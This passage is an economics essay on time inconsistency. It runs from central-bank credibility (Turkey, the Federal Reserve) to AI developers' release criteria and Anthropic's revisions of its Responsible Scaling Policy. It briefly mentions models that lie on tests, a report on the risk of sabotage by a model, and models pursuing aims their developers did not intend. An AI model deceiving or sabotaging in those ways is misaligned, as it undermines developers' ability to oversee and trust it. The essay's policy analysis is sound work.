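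Turkey offers a more direct test. It gave its central bank independence in 2001, and inflation fell from above 50 per cent to below 10 within a few years. In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to appoint and dismiss the bank's governors by decree. He removed one in July 2019, another in November 2020, and a third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the interest rate to 19 per cent. The lira fell sharply on the next trading day. The new governor left the rate at 19 per cent for six months, so investors were evidently reacting to who would make the later decisions.

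The bank then cut its rate to 14 per cent by the end of 2021 and kept cutting as inflation rose. Inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022, with the interest rate at 10.5 per cent. Energy prices were rising everywhere at the time, but euro-area inflation peaked at just under 11 per cent. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised the rate to 50 per cent, and inflation fell to about 31 per cent by the end of 2025.

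Turkey's experience is unusually clear evidence that control of a central bank matters, but it is weaker evidence about why. Erdoğan said repeatedly that high interest rates cause inflation, a view nearly all economists reject. A president who believes that would cut rates even if he couldn't exploit anyone's expectations, so Turkey's inflation could have come from a mistaken theory rather than time inconsistency.

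### The inflation that began in 2021

In 2021 inflation rose in almost every rich country, as demand recovered from the pandemic faster than supply. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up energy and food prices. American inflation, measured by the PCE index, peaked at about 7 per cent in mid-2022, and British consumer price inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent that October. Independent central banks with public inflation targets did not prevent the rise, and most responded slowly because they expected it to pass by itself.

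The episode tested whether people would keep believing in the targets, and on the whole they did. In late 2022 professional forecasters expected euro-area inflation of 5 per cent over the following year, but only about 2.2 per cent five years ahead. American long-run forecasts also stayed fairly close to the target. If people had concluded that their central banks secretly wanted more inflation, the long-run forecasts should have risen too.

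Anchored expectations let a central bank reduce inflation with fewer job losses, because bringing inflation down causes a recession only if people expected it to stay high. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 per cent in 2023. By the end of 2024 inflation was below 3 per cent, while unemployment had risen only from about 3.5 per cent to a little above 4. In the early 1980s, when the public had much less faith in the Federal Reserve, unemployment exceeded 10 per cent even though inflation fell by a smaller proportion.

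Credibility does not explain all of this. Supply chains recovered and energy prices fell, which would have lowered inflation under any central bank. Long-run forecasts may also stay near 2 per cent because forecasters remember three decades of low inflation, whatever caused it. And since nearly all rich countries had independent central banks by 2021, there were very few without one to compare them with.

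Vansteenberghe looked more closely at what people doubted, using a survey in which the European Central Bank asks forecasters how likely they think various inflation rates are. Their answers show how uncertain each of them is. If forecasters doubted the bank's intentions, they should be most uncertain about the distant future, and more uncertain when inflation is far from the target in either direction. Between 1999 and 2026, they were instead less uncertain about longer horizons. Their uncertainty rose steadily with expected inflation above 2 per cent, but did not change with it below that level.

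Vansteenberghe explains this by a different kind of doubt. After an energy shock, a good central bank tolerates some of the extra inflation to avoid a deep recession. The right amount depends on the size of the shock and how long it will last, which the bank can only estimate. If inflation is 4 per cent, nobody can tell whether the bank is tolerating the right amount or has unknowingly let its target drift. In Canzoneri's model the bank knew what it had intended, but here the bank is uncertain too, so publishing everything it knows would not help. Vansteenberghe accepts that the data cannot separate this doubt from other reasons why uncertainty rises with inflation, such as larger shocks.

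In the United States, uncertainty used to rise quickly with expected inflation, but since 1992 it has risen only about a fifth as fast. The change followed the disinflation of the early 1980s under Paul Volcker and came well before 2012, when the Federal Reserve first announced a 2 per cent target. This suggests the Federal Reserve earned its credibility mainly through its actions, though the target may have helped to maintain it.

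That credibility has had to last a long time, because American inflation has been above 2 per cent since the spring of 2021. The rate in October 2026 was 3.8 per cent, higher than a year earlier. A few more years like this would test that credibility much more than the 2022 spike did, because forecasters could no longer attribute the overshoot to a single run of bad luck.

### The promise to make up for low inflation

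Through most of the 2010s, US inflation was below 2 per cent and interest rates were close to zero, which left the Federal Reserve little room to cut rates in a recession. In August 2020 it announced that after periods when inflation had been persistently below 2 per cent, it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for some time. It wanted to keep average inflation, and people's expectations of it, from falling.

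A promise of this kind is time-inconsistent, as a version of the earlier two-year example shows. Let π be inflation relative to the target, and suppose that a slump in the first year would leave output 2.4 per cent below its sustainable level even with the interest rate at zero. The bank cannot cut further, but it can lower the real interest rate by making people expect more inflation next year. If each point of expected inflation raises output by 1 per cent, then

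y₁ = πe₂ − 2.4

As before, π₁ = πe₂ + y₁ and π₂ = y₂, and λ is 0.5. If people believe the promise, the total loss is

½(2π₂ − 2.4)² + ¼(π₂ − 2.4)² + ¾π₂²

which is smallest when π₂ = 1. The bank should therefore promise 3 per cent inflation in the second year. The table shows actual inflation, with a target of 2 per cent.

| Situation | Inflation, year 1 | Output gap, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Output gap, year 2 | Total loss |
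|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank promises 3 per cent and keeps the promise | 1.6 | −1.4 | 3 | 1 | 1.32 |
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 1.6 | −1.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Bank has discretion and people foresee its choice | −0.4 | −2.4 | 2 | 0 | 4.32 |

By the second year the slump is over, and the bank would rather have 2 per cent inflation than the 3 per cent it promised. People who foresee this do not expect higher inflation, so the promise does not help them during the slump. The bank is tempted to create too little inflation here, rather than too much as in the usual case. A banker as averse to inflation as the one Rogoff proposed would find this promise especially hard to keep.

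The Federal Reserve never faced this test. Inflation passed 2 per cent in March 2021 and soon rose far above what the Fed had intended. In September 2020 the Fed had also said that it would keep its rate near zero until employment had recovered fully and inflation was on course to exceed 2 per cent for some time. Critics blame this guidance for the Fed not raising rates until March 2022. It probably contributed, but the Bank of England, which had made no such promise, began raising rates only three months earlier, and inflation peaked higher in the UK.

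In August 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped its promise to make up for past shortfalls in inflation and returned to aiming for 2 per cent regardless of them. Jerome Powell, then its chair, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant. Inflation had by then more than made up for the low years, so the Federal Reserve did not break its word. But it had written the promise itself and could delete it after five years without anyone's approval. If interest rates reach zero again, when a similar promise would be most useful, people will have good reason to doubt it.

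### The Federal Reserve under pressure

President Donald Trump has pressed the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates in both his terms, mostly in public. Drechsel's measure would largely miss this, because the Federal Reserve chair's calendars show only nine contacts with Trump in the first term. In August 2025 Trump went further and tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over allegations about her mortgage applications, which she denies. No president had tried to remove a governor before, and the law allows it only "for cause", a term it does not define.

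On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed Cook to stay in her post while her case continues, as reported in CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*. The Court also held that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, ending the protection from dismissal that had covered members of other independent agencies since 1935.

The two decisions make the Federal Reserve an exception among independent agencies. The Court accepted the general argument about such agencies and still left Cook in place, so a president can no longer use that argument to gain control of the Fed. However, the strength of this protection depends on what counts as "cause" for removal, which the June ruling did not finally settle. If an unproven allegation about a governor's private affairs were enough, a president could replace the governors one at a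 time, and their fourteen-year terms would give them little protection. Turkey's currency fell before its interest rate did, so the damage from such a ruling could begin before a new majority had voted on anything.

Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose to succeed Powell, became chair of the Federal Reserve in the spring of 2026 and gave *Keynote remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026) at the Jackson Hole conference in August. He has kept the 2 per cent inflation target and set up task forces to review how the Federal Reserve works. There is little sign so far that the bank has given in to political pressure, since investors in early December expected it to raise its interest rate. But the rate was already below what most versions of the Taylor rule prescribed, and one increase would not show how the bank would behave in a recession or before an election.

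Warsh has also moved away from forward guidance, the practice of telling the public where interest rates are likely to go. One argument for this is that a bank that guides investors closely learns little from market prices, because they only reflect its own statements. Another is that in 2021 the guidance was out of date by the time it mattered. The drawback is that a central bank relies on promises about future policy to reduce the stabilisation bias, and to stimulate the economy when its interest rate is already at zero.

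## Whether AI developers face the same problem

AI developers make promises about what they will do in conditions that have not yet arisen, as the Federal Reserve does when it gives guidance on interest rates. Those with the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, must regularly decide whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, and whether to widen who may use it and for what. A more capable model earns more money and can do more good, but it may also be more dangerous. For example, it might help someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon.

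### Release criteria

A release criterion is a condition, written in advance, that a developer must meet before an expansion decision. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains the usual form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay release or further training until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment.

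In Karnofsky's main example, the dangerous capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. Nobody can test for the capability directly, since that would mean making a weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and can leave a safety margin by acting when a model comes near the threshold.

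An if-then commitment is a state-contingent rule like the Taylor rule, but it depends on test results instead of inflation and the output gap. Developers publish such rules in frontier safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, dates the first policy to September 2023 and counts twelve developers with one by 2025. A comparison called *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* points out that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use different names for similar things. The companies wrote their policies voluntarily and can rewrite them, so the rules carry little commitment.

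Hardly anyone seems to have compared these promises directly with a central bank's. The financial comparison that caught on in 2026 was with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. According to an article in Lawfare, its author proposed a similar body for AI in April, and Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had taken up the idea by July. These proposals concern who should supervise developers and don't settle whether a developer's own promises are time-inconsistent.

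### Who relies on the promise

Time inconsistency arises only when other people act early on what they expect someone to decide later. A developer's staff do this when they choose where to work; a researcher who worries about AI, for example, may join a company because it has promised to stop if its tests go badly. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about Anthropic's policy, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that some employees believed the promise and used it to reassure outsiders.

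Legislators may leave a danger alone if they think companies have dealt with it. A voluntary policy can also make a law easier to write. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of aviation, where standards that airlines adopted voluntarily later became the basis for federal regulation. Rivals may respond to a developer's promise by slowing down or by trying to take its customers. Customers probably rely on the promise least, because a firm that builds a product on an AI model mainly wants the model to work and remain available. A strict release criterion might even deter such a firm.

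The problem also requires that these people cannot undo what they have done by the time the developer decides whether to keep its promise. None of them is as stuck as a household that has put its goods into storage. Staff can resign, customers can switch, legislators can pass a law and rivals can speed up. But a researcher who resigns leaves behind the model they helped to build. Dempsey, in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, adds that the threat to leave works only while skilled people are scarce. A legislature may need a year or more to pass a law, whereas a developer can release a finished model in a day. The developer therefore has some time to benefit from breaking a promise, as a central bank does while wage contracts run.

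### What the developer gains, and who foresees it

Suppose a developer has already hired its researchers, legislators have left it alone, and it then finishes a model that falls short of its release criterion. The developer can't recover the money it spent on training, just as the firm in the patent example can't recover its research costs. Its promise to withhold such a model cost nothing while dangerous capabilities seemed remote, but now every month of delay loses revenue.

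A developer can depart from a release criterion without being time-inconsistent, for example by ignoring a result because the test was faulty. It has no such excuse if it has learned only that delay is expensive. Outsiders find it hard to tell which reason applies, because the developer usually runs the tests and interprets them. If releasing an unsafe model would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, the developer will want to hold it back even without a criterion.

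The last condition is that people foresee the departure. In 2024 the policy writers Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, but the employees who spoke of the mast evidently expected otherwise. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders now say that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. People who think so can protect themselves by working elsewhere or pressing for laws, and the developer then loses the benefit of being believed.

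The four conditions therefore hold in part. They fit staff and legislators best, and customers least.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a developer, because it can hire more easily and faces less regulation. Its new model then falls short of the release criterion. If the developer holds the model back, it loses 6 in revenue. If it goes ahead, it bears 2 of the expected harm itself. The last column adds a rival, to which the developer loses a further 8 if it holds back.

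| Situation | Developer's total, no rival | Developer's total, with rival |
|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the developer keeps it | 4 | −4 |
| People believe the promise and the developer breaks it | 8 | 8 |
| Nobody believes the promise and the developer goes ahead | −2 | −2 |

Without a rival, the outcomes rank in the same order as in the inflation example. Once people have acted on the promise, the developer has its 10 whether or not it keeps its word, so it would rather lose 2 by breaking the promise than 6 by keeping it. People who foresee this don't believe the promise, and the developer ends up with −2. If it could bind itself, it would get 4, so it would give up as much as 6 for a way to do so.

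This result depends on how much other people rely on the promise. If being believed were worth only 3, a kept promise would yield −3, and the developer would be better off making no promise. The developer wants to be bound only if being believed is worth more than 4, the extra loss from holding back.

With a rival, the developer is even more tempted to break its promise, since it gets 8 if it breaks it and −4 if it keeps it. But it no longer wants to bind itself, because −4 is worse than the −2 it gets when nobody believes it. Its problem is now competition, like that of the state that disarms alone. A central bank in the standard model, by contrast, gains from binding itself whatever other central banks do. Time inconsistency and competition can also occur together. If the developer lost 5 to the rival through restraint instead of 8, keeping its promise would give it −1, and it would still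 want to be bound because −1 is better than −2.

Anthropic said it changed its policy because of competition. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the protections that each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That explanation matches the last column, but a developer in the middle column would also go ahead and could use competition as an excuse. Rivals already existed when Anthropic made the promise, so the explanation is more convincing if they have since become a greater threat than the company expected.

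The two problems need different remedies. If both companies hold back, neither takes customers from the other, and each can get 4 instead of −2. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, only if it depends on the other side's conduct. A developer might promise to hold back as long as its rival does. Something would still have to enforce that promise, because each company could get at least 8 by cheating. The rival must also prefer joint restraint to a race, and Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

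### Models of races with pledges

Several economists and computer scientists have modelled AI races in which developers can make pledges. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), two firms each choose when to release an AI model. The model improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. Qi finds that pledges change nothing if the firms can ignore them. If breaking a pledge is impossible or punished, both firms can wait longer and earn more.

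In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70 per cent of the market, and time is in arbitrary units. A firm without a rival would release at 2.4, when its AI model has reached 91 per cent of its highest possible quality. The best time for society would be 2.64, because waiting also reduces harm to the public. Qi calculates that two rivals will both release at 0.38, with quality at only 32 per cent. Each then earns a discounted profit of 0.15 in the example's units. If both could bind themselves to wait until 2.4, each would earn 0.36. But a firm that broke its pledge and released just before the other would earn 0.50.

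The prediction that both firms will rush seems to be a mistake. A firm whose rival releases at 0.38 could wait until 2.4, take the smaller share of the market and earn 0.21, which is more than the 0.15 it gets by releasing at 0.38 too. So only one firm should rush, and by Qi's formulas it also earns 0.21. Pledges by both firms are still worthwhile, since 0.36 is more than 0.21.

A pledge by a single firm also helps. If one firm binds itself to wait until 2.4, the other no longer fears that its rival will release first, and does best by releasing just before 2.4. The bound firm earns 0.21, no less than in the race, because the other firm was hurrying only for fear of being second. If there were a third firm that had made no pledge, the race would start again.

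*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that commitment can help in some circumstances. In its model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share that goes to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer from a catastrophe. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

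These results give a developer some reason to bind itself even when it has rivals, but they depend on their assumptions. Qi assumes that more development always makes a model safer and that a fully developed model does no harm. That is reasonable for faults that more testing would remove, but not for a model whose danger comes from its capability, such as knowledge of how to make weapons. With such a model, waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to work on protections.

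Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied what happens when developers copy whichever behaviour has been most successful. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but skipping them risks a disaster that destroys its gains. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both developers in a race do better without them when the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, the practice of taking precautions spreads by itself. Between those figures, both developers would do better if they both took precautions, but the practice of skipping them spreads instead.

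Two developers in this model can agree to take precautions, and one that breaks the agreement may face a punishment that slows it down. Such pledges reduce careless behaviour in the middle range of risk without discouraging fast work where the risk is low. They work less well when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, and some developers then break their pledges. The model assumes that each developer can see what the other does, and it counts only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt bystanders, precautions would be worth taking at risks below 33 per cent, and a voluntary pledge between developers might not cover those cases.

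### How AI differs from money

In the standard models of inflation, the central bank wants what the public wants. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model, however, would fall on people who neither work for the developer nor buy from it. Suppose that outsiders also lose 20 if the developer in the illustrative example goes ahead. Society then loses 22 if the developer goes ahead and 6 if it holds back. The 6 excludes the 8 that the developer loses to its rival, which is no loss to society if the rival gains as much, but the benefit of restraint disappears if the rival then releases an equally dangerous model. The harm to outsiders strengthens the case for binding developers, including those that do not want to be bound. But the problem here is a conflict of aims, like the mayor's unwanted stadium, and it would justify limits on developers even if their promises were time-consistent. Outsiders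 who foresee a broken promise also cannot protect themselves, as workers can by asking for higher wages.

A central bank can reverse high inflation, although it may have to cause a recession. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, or undo an epidemic. Irreversible harm makes reputation a weaker safeguard. In the illustrative example without a rival, a developer that breaks a promise gains 4 now and loses 6 in the next round if nobody believes it then. A discount factor of about 0.67 would therefore be enough to make it keep the promise, the same figure as for the central bank. This assumes there is a next round, and a developer that expects its next model to decide the race has little reason to protect its reputation afterwards. Checks before release are therefore preferable to penalties later. A mistaken pause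 may also be hard to reverse if a careful developer loses its place among the leaders.

Inflation is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) notes that "AI safety" has at least four meanings in different communities. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that AI companies decide what safety means, test their own models and interpret the results, and that they share no threshold for danger. Tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Even when a company sets a numerical limit, it can dispute whether the limit applies. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI limited how often a model could lie on one test, then said that the limit did not apply to a coding model that exceeded it.

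Outsiders, like the public in Canzoneri's model, therefore cannot tell an honest misjudgment from a broken promise. Private information is a reason to allow some discretion, but a legal cap like the one Athey and colleagues recommended needs a number that everyone can see. Without such a number, a strict rule may fail to prevent the danger, and nobody can check how a developer uses its discretion.

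McCallum's view that central bankers can simply decline the temptation is harder to apply to a company that has to earn a return for its investors. A commentary from the National University of Singapore observes that those best placed to call for a pause in AI development also have the largest stakes in continuing. Rost adds that rivals can undercut a company that spends heavily on safety. These pressures favour limits that the company does not control. But being trusted can also be profitable, because it makes it easier to hire people and avoid regulation. A company that values these benefits enough will want its promises to be binding.

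The best argument for discretion is that knowledge about AI changes quickly. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* argues that the prospect of radical change is a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes them hard to write, because nobody knows what the change will bring. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accordingly asks for institutions that can revise their standards as evidence comes in. OpenAI has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but rules for AI really are hard to write in advance. In Kocherlakota's comparison, discretion is better if the things nobody could write into a rule matter more than the decision-maker's bias. For AI, both are probably large. Economists can estimate a central bank's bias from decades of inflation figures, but no comparable data exist for AI developers.

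### Policies that are too weak or too rigid

Hermle and Leicht expected AI companies to discard their safety policies because of how they raise money. Training an advanced model costs enormous sums, and investors and suppliers of computing power will support whichever developer seems most likely to repay them. A developer that gave up profitable releases would soon lose its place among the leaders. Outsiders can't make a company follow its own policy or stop the company from changing it. Hermle and Leicht also doubted that public pressure would help, since Meta had published no such policy at the time and its AI business had not suffered. They feared that the policies would lead legislators to believe that companies had the danger under control.

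Their argument requires only that companies seek profit, and would apply even if nobody relied on the promises. But it does not rule out that a company might want to be bound. In the middle column of the example, a developer that cares only about its own total prefers a binding promise to one that nobody believes. The argument is strongest against policies that a company can rewrite by itself.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its policy, worries more about promises that are too rigid. A promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its writers foresee the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they do not. A company might have to work on a protection that no longer matters much and neglect a more useful one, or its staff might satisfy the wording of a requirement and ignore its purpose. Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious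 but achievable, and relies on embarrassment to make companies pursue them.

Karnofsky also argues that a strict rule can distort the measurements it depends on. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a long pause, everyone involved is under pressure to find that it has not. A central bank that had to follow the Taylor rule using its own estimate of the output gap would face similar pressure. This is a serious objection to letting developers judge their own compliance with a strict rule, but a weaker one if someone else applies the rule.

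None of this removes time inconsistency, however. A developer that is free to change its policy when the evidence changes is also free to change it when the policy has only become more burdensome to keep. Embarrassment may be enough to prevent small departures, but in the example it would have to reduce the developer's payoff by more than 4, or by more than 12 with the rival.

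## What AI developers have done with their published criteria

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. It keeps the old versions online with notes on the changes. The policy is therefore the fullest record of what a developer does with its release criteria as its models approach the limits.

A company that loosens a criterion may be time-inconsistent, but competition, learning or bad drafting could also explain the change. The table lists the evidence that would support each explanation.

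| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | The company loosens the criterion when keeping it becomes costly, and would do so even without rivals |
| Competition | The company loosens the criterion because rivals do not match it, and tightens it again if they do |
| Learning | The company can point to evidence it lacked before, and some of its changes make the criterion stricter |
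| Bad drafting | The wording does not fit its purpose, and the company repairs it without giving up protection |

Timing alone rarely shows why a developer changed a criterion. A change made just before the criterion starts to apply looks like time inconsistency, but it may instead correct faults that people discovered when they first had to apply the wording.

### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

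The first policy grouped its required protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic could not put the next set in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it would pause development and release.

Williams and Freund quote the policy's only exception concerning other developers, which was for an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe, where AI could help to stop it. An exception this rare barely weakens a promise. It resembles the escape clause in Lohmann's model of central banking, which matters only after a very large shock.

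Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote to the second version of its policy, in October 2024. It could now lower its own protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case it would also invest significantly in urging the American government to regulate. Several developers were working at a similar level, so this condition could easily be met in an ordinary year. Anthropic's promise to pause now depended on what its rivals did.

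Competition explains this change best. Anthropic had no finished model that needed the wider clause, so it gained nothing immediately. But a company that expects to be tempted might prepare its excuse early. Internal drafts from 2024 could show whether Anthropic was worried about particular rivals or about the burden of its own promise.

### Loosening and tightening before 2026

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year before issuing the second version and admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tasks the policy specified. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months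 to six. It responded to the problem with the safety margin by dropping the requirement for a fixed margin.

Learning is a plausible explanation here. Anthropic reported the lapses itself and gained very little from a three-day delay. It argued that frequent deadlines had made its teams rush, and that nobody could yet predict the right safety margin with confidence.

Other revisions tightened some criteria and loosened others. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for models that could help a state's weapons programme. In the March revision it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had developed models at the level below. Broadly, Anthropic added thresholds for abilities that it thought its models still lacked, and loosened procedures that it already had to follow. Time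 inconsistency would produce this pattern, since a promise about a distant ability requires little of a company at the time. But a company also learns most about the procedures it uses, which could explain why Anthropic loosened those.

The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to excuse. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights from theft. The standard already excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working under a foreign state's influence. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude attacks by all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

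The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. The standard was meant for models that could help many people make weapons, and those people are more likely to get that help by tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards than by using a stolen copy. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it does not seem to depend on anything Anthropic learned that spring, so the company could have made it in its March revision.

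Bad drafting and time inconsistency both fit this case. Which one explains it depends on whether Anthropic could have met the old wording by 22 May. If so, the company gained little from the change. Otherwise, the old wording would have held back a finished model, and the company changed the rule instead.

### Dropping the pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

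That admission weakens the argument from competition. The 2024 clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, so the company could have kept its promise and used the exception only if it needed to. Williams and Freund reply that relying on the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The new policy has the same drawback, because Anthropic may still justify going ahead by comparing its models with those of rivals, although its board must then approve the decision.

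The other reason for the rewrite was Karnofsky's argument that the threat of a pause distorts the tests that would trigger it. What Anthropic wrote two weeks earlier gives this some support. One of its thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

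In version 3.0 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a much higher one, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic also dropped the lower threshold's requirement to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It had addressed the subject in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it removed the threshold just when it had difficulty saying that its models were below that level.

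Karnofsky's account is usually read as an argument that the rule was badly drafted, but it also describes time inconsistency. Staff feel pressure to find a model safe only if the company would rather go ahead than pause. When the company made the promise, it wanted to pause if a test result was worrying. If it still did, such a result would be unwelcome, but nobody would have a reason to avoid it. The temptation to break the promise therefore arose during testing instead of at the release decision.

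The best explanation is therefore that competition and time inconsistency both played a part, and that the way the rule was drafted made both worse. Separating the two would require knowing what Anthropic would do without close rivals. The new policy may eventually provide a test, because the company still promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead. If it kept that promise despite a large sacrifice, that would support its claim that competition was the main problem. If it instead found reasons to doubt its lead whenever a delay would require a large sacrifice, that would point to time inconsistency.

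### Was the promise ever binding?

Karnofsky acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to the mast. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This describes the documents correctly, but the critic who recalled employees using the mast image was complaining about what staff had told people. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that it was bound and failed to correct it.

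The impression was probably valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of people the company has tried to recruit joined because of some responsible practice for which it was known. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He does not say how many people came because of the promise to pause. If some did, they acted on a promise that the company could withdraw after they had joined, which meets the first of the four conditions for time inconsistency.

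Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, so losing the commitment worried them less than it worried other people, but their first reaction was still rather negative. They thought breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while actually pausing would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. In their view, a report that admits to high risk and then defends going ahead will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

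After studying the policy, they became more positive. Anthropic had kept its existing protections and promised to publish more about the risks, including those of models that only its own staff use. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They still criticised Anthropic for largely grading its own work, for doing less to promote regulation than its argument implied, and for making fewer unconditional promises than it could have. It might, for example, have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

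Their case for honesty is convincing about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but it does not excuse the earlier promise. If outside experts could see that the company would probably not pause, the company was in a good position to see it too, and could have told the people who were relying on the promise.

### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by the most capable states, for example, is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists public goals of the kind Karnofsky prefers, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

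Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, which can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

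These conditions are sensible for a company whose problem is competition. With a clear lead, it loses little to rivals by waiting. If rivals are careful, it can match them without falling behind. But the default matters a lot when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be, because companies in this industry keep their best models secret. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it could show that an exception applied. Now it may continue unless it has clear evidence that it must delay, and it judges the evidence itself.

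Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Some added oversight, for example by letting Anthropic's trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report. The latest, version 3.4, requires the company to say publicly when it removes material from a published report. It also requires that at least 200 employees see the complete text, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

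One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to develop, by January 2027, a way of finding weaknesses in its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026. A public goal can therefore motivate work without a threat to pause, as Karnofsky expected. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, and the goal did not require it to give up a release.

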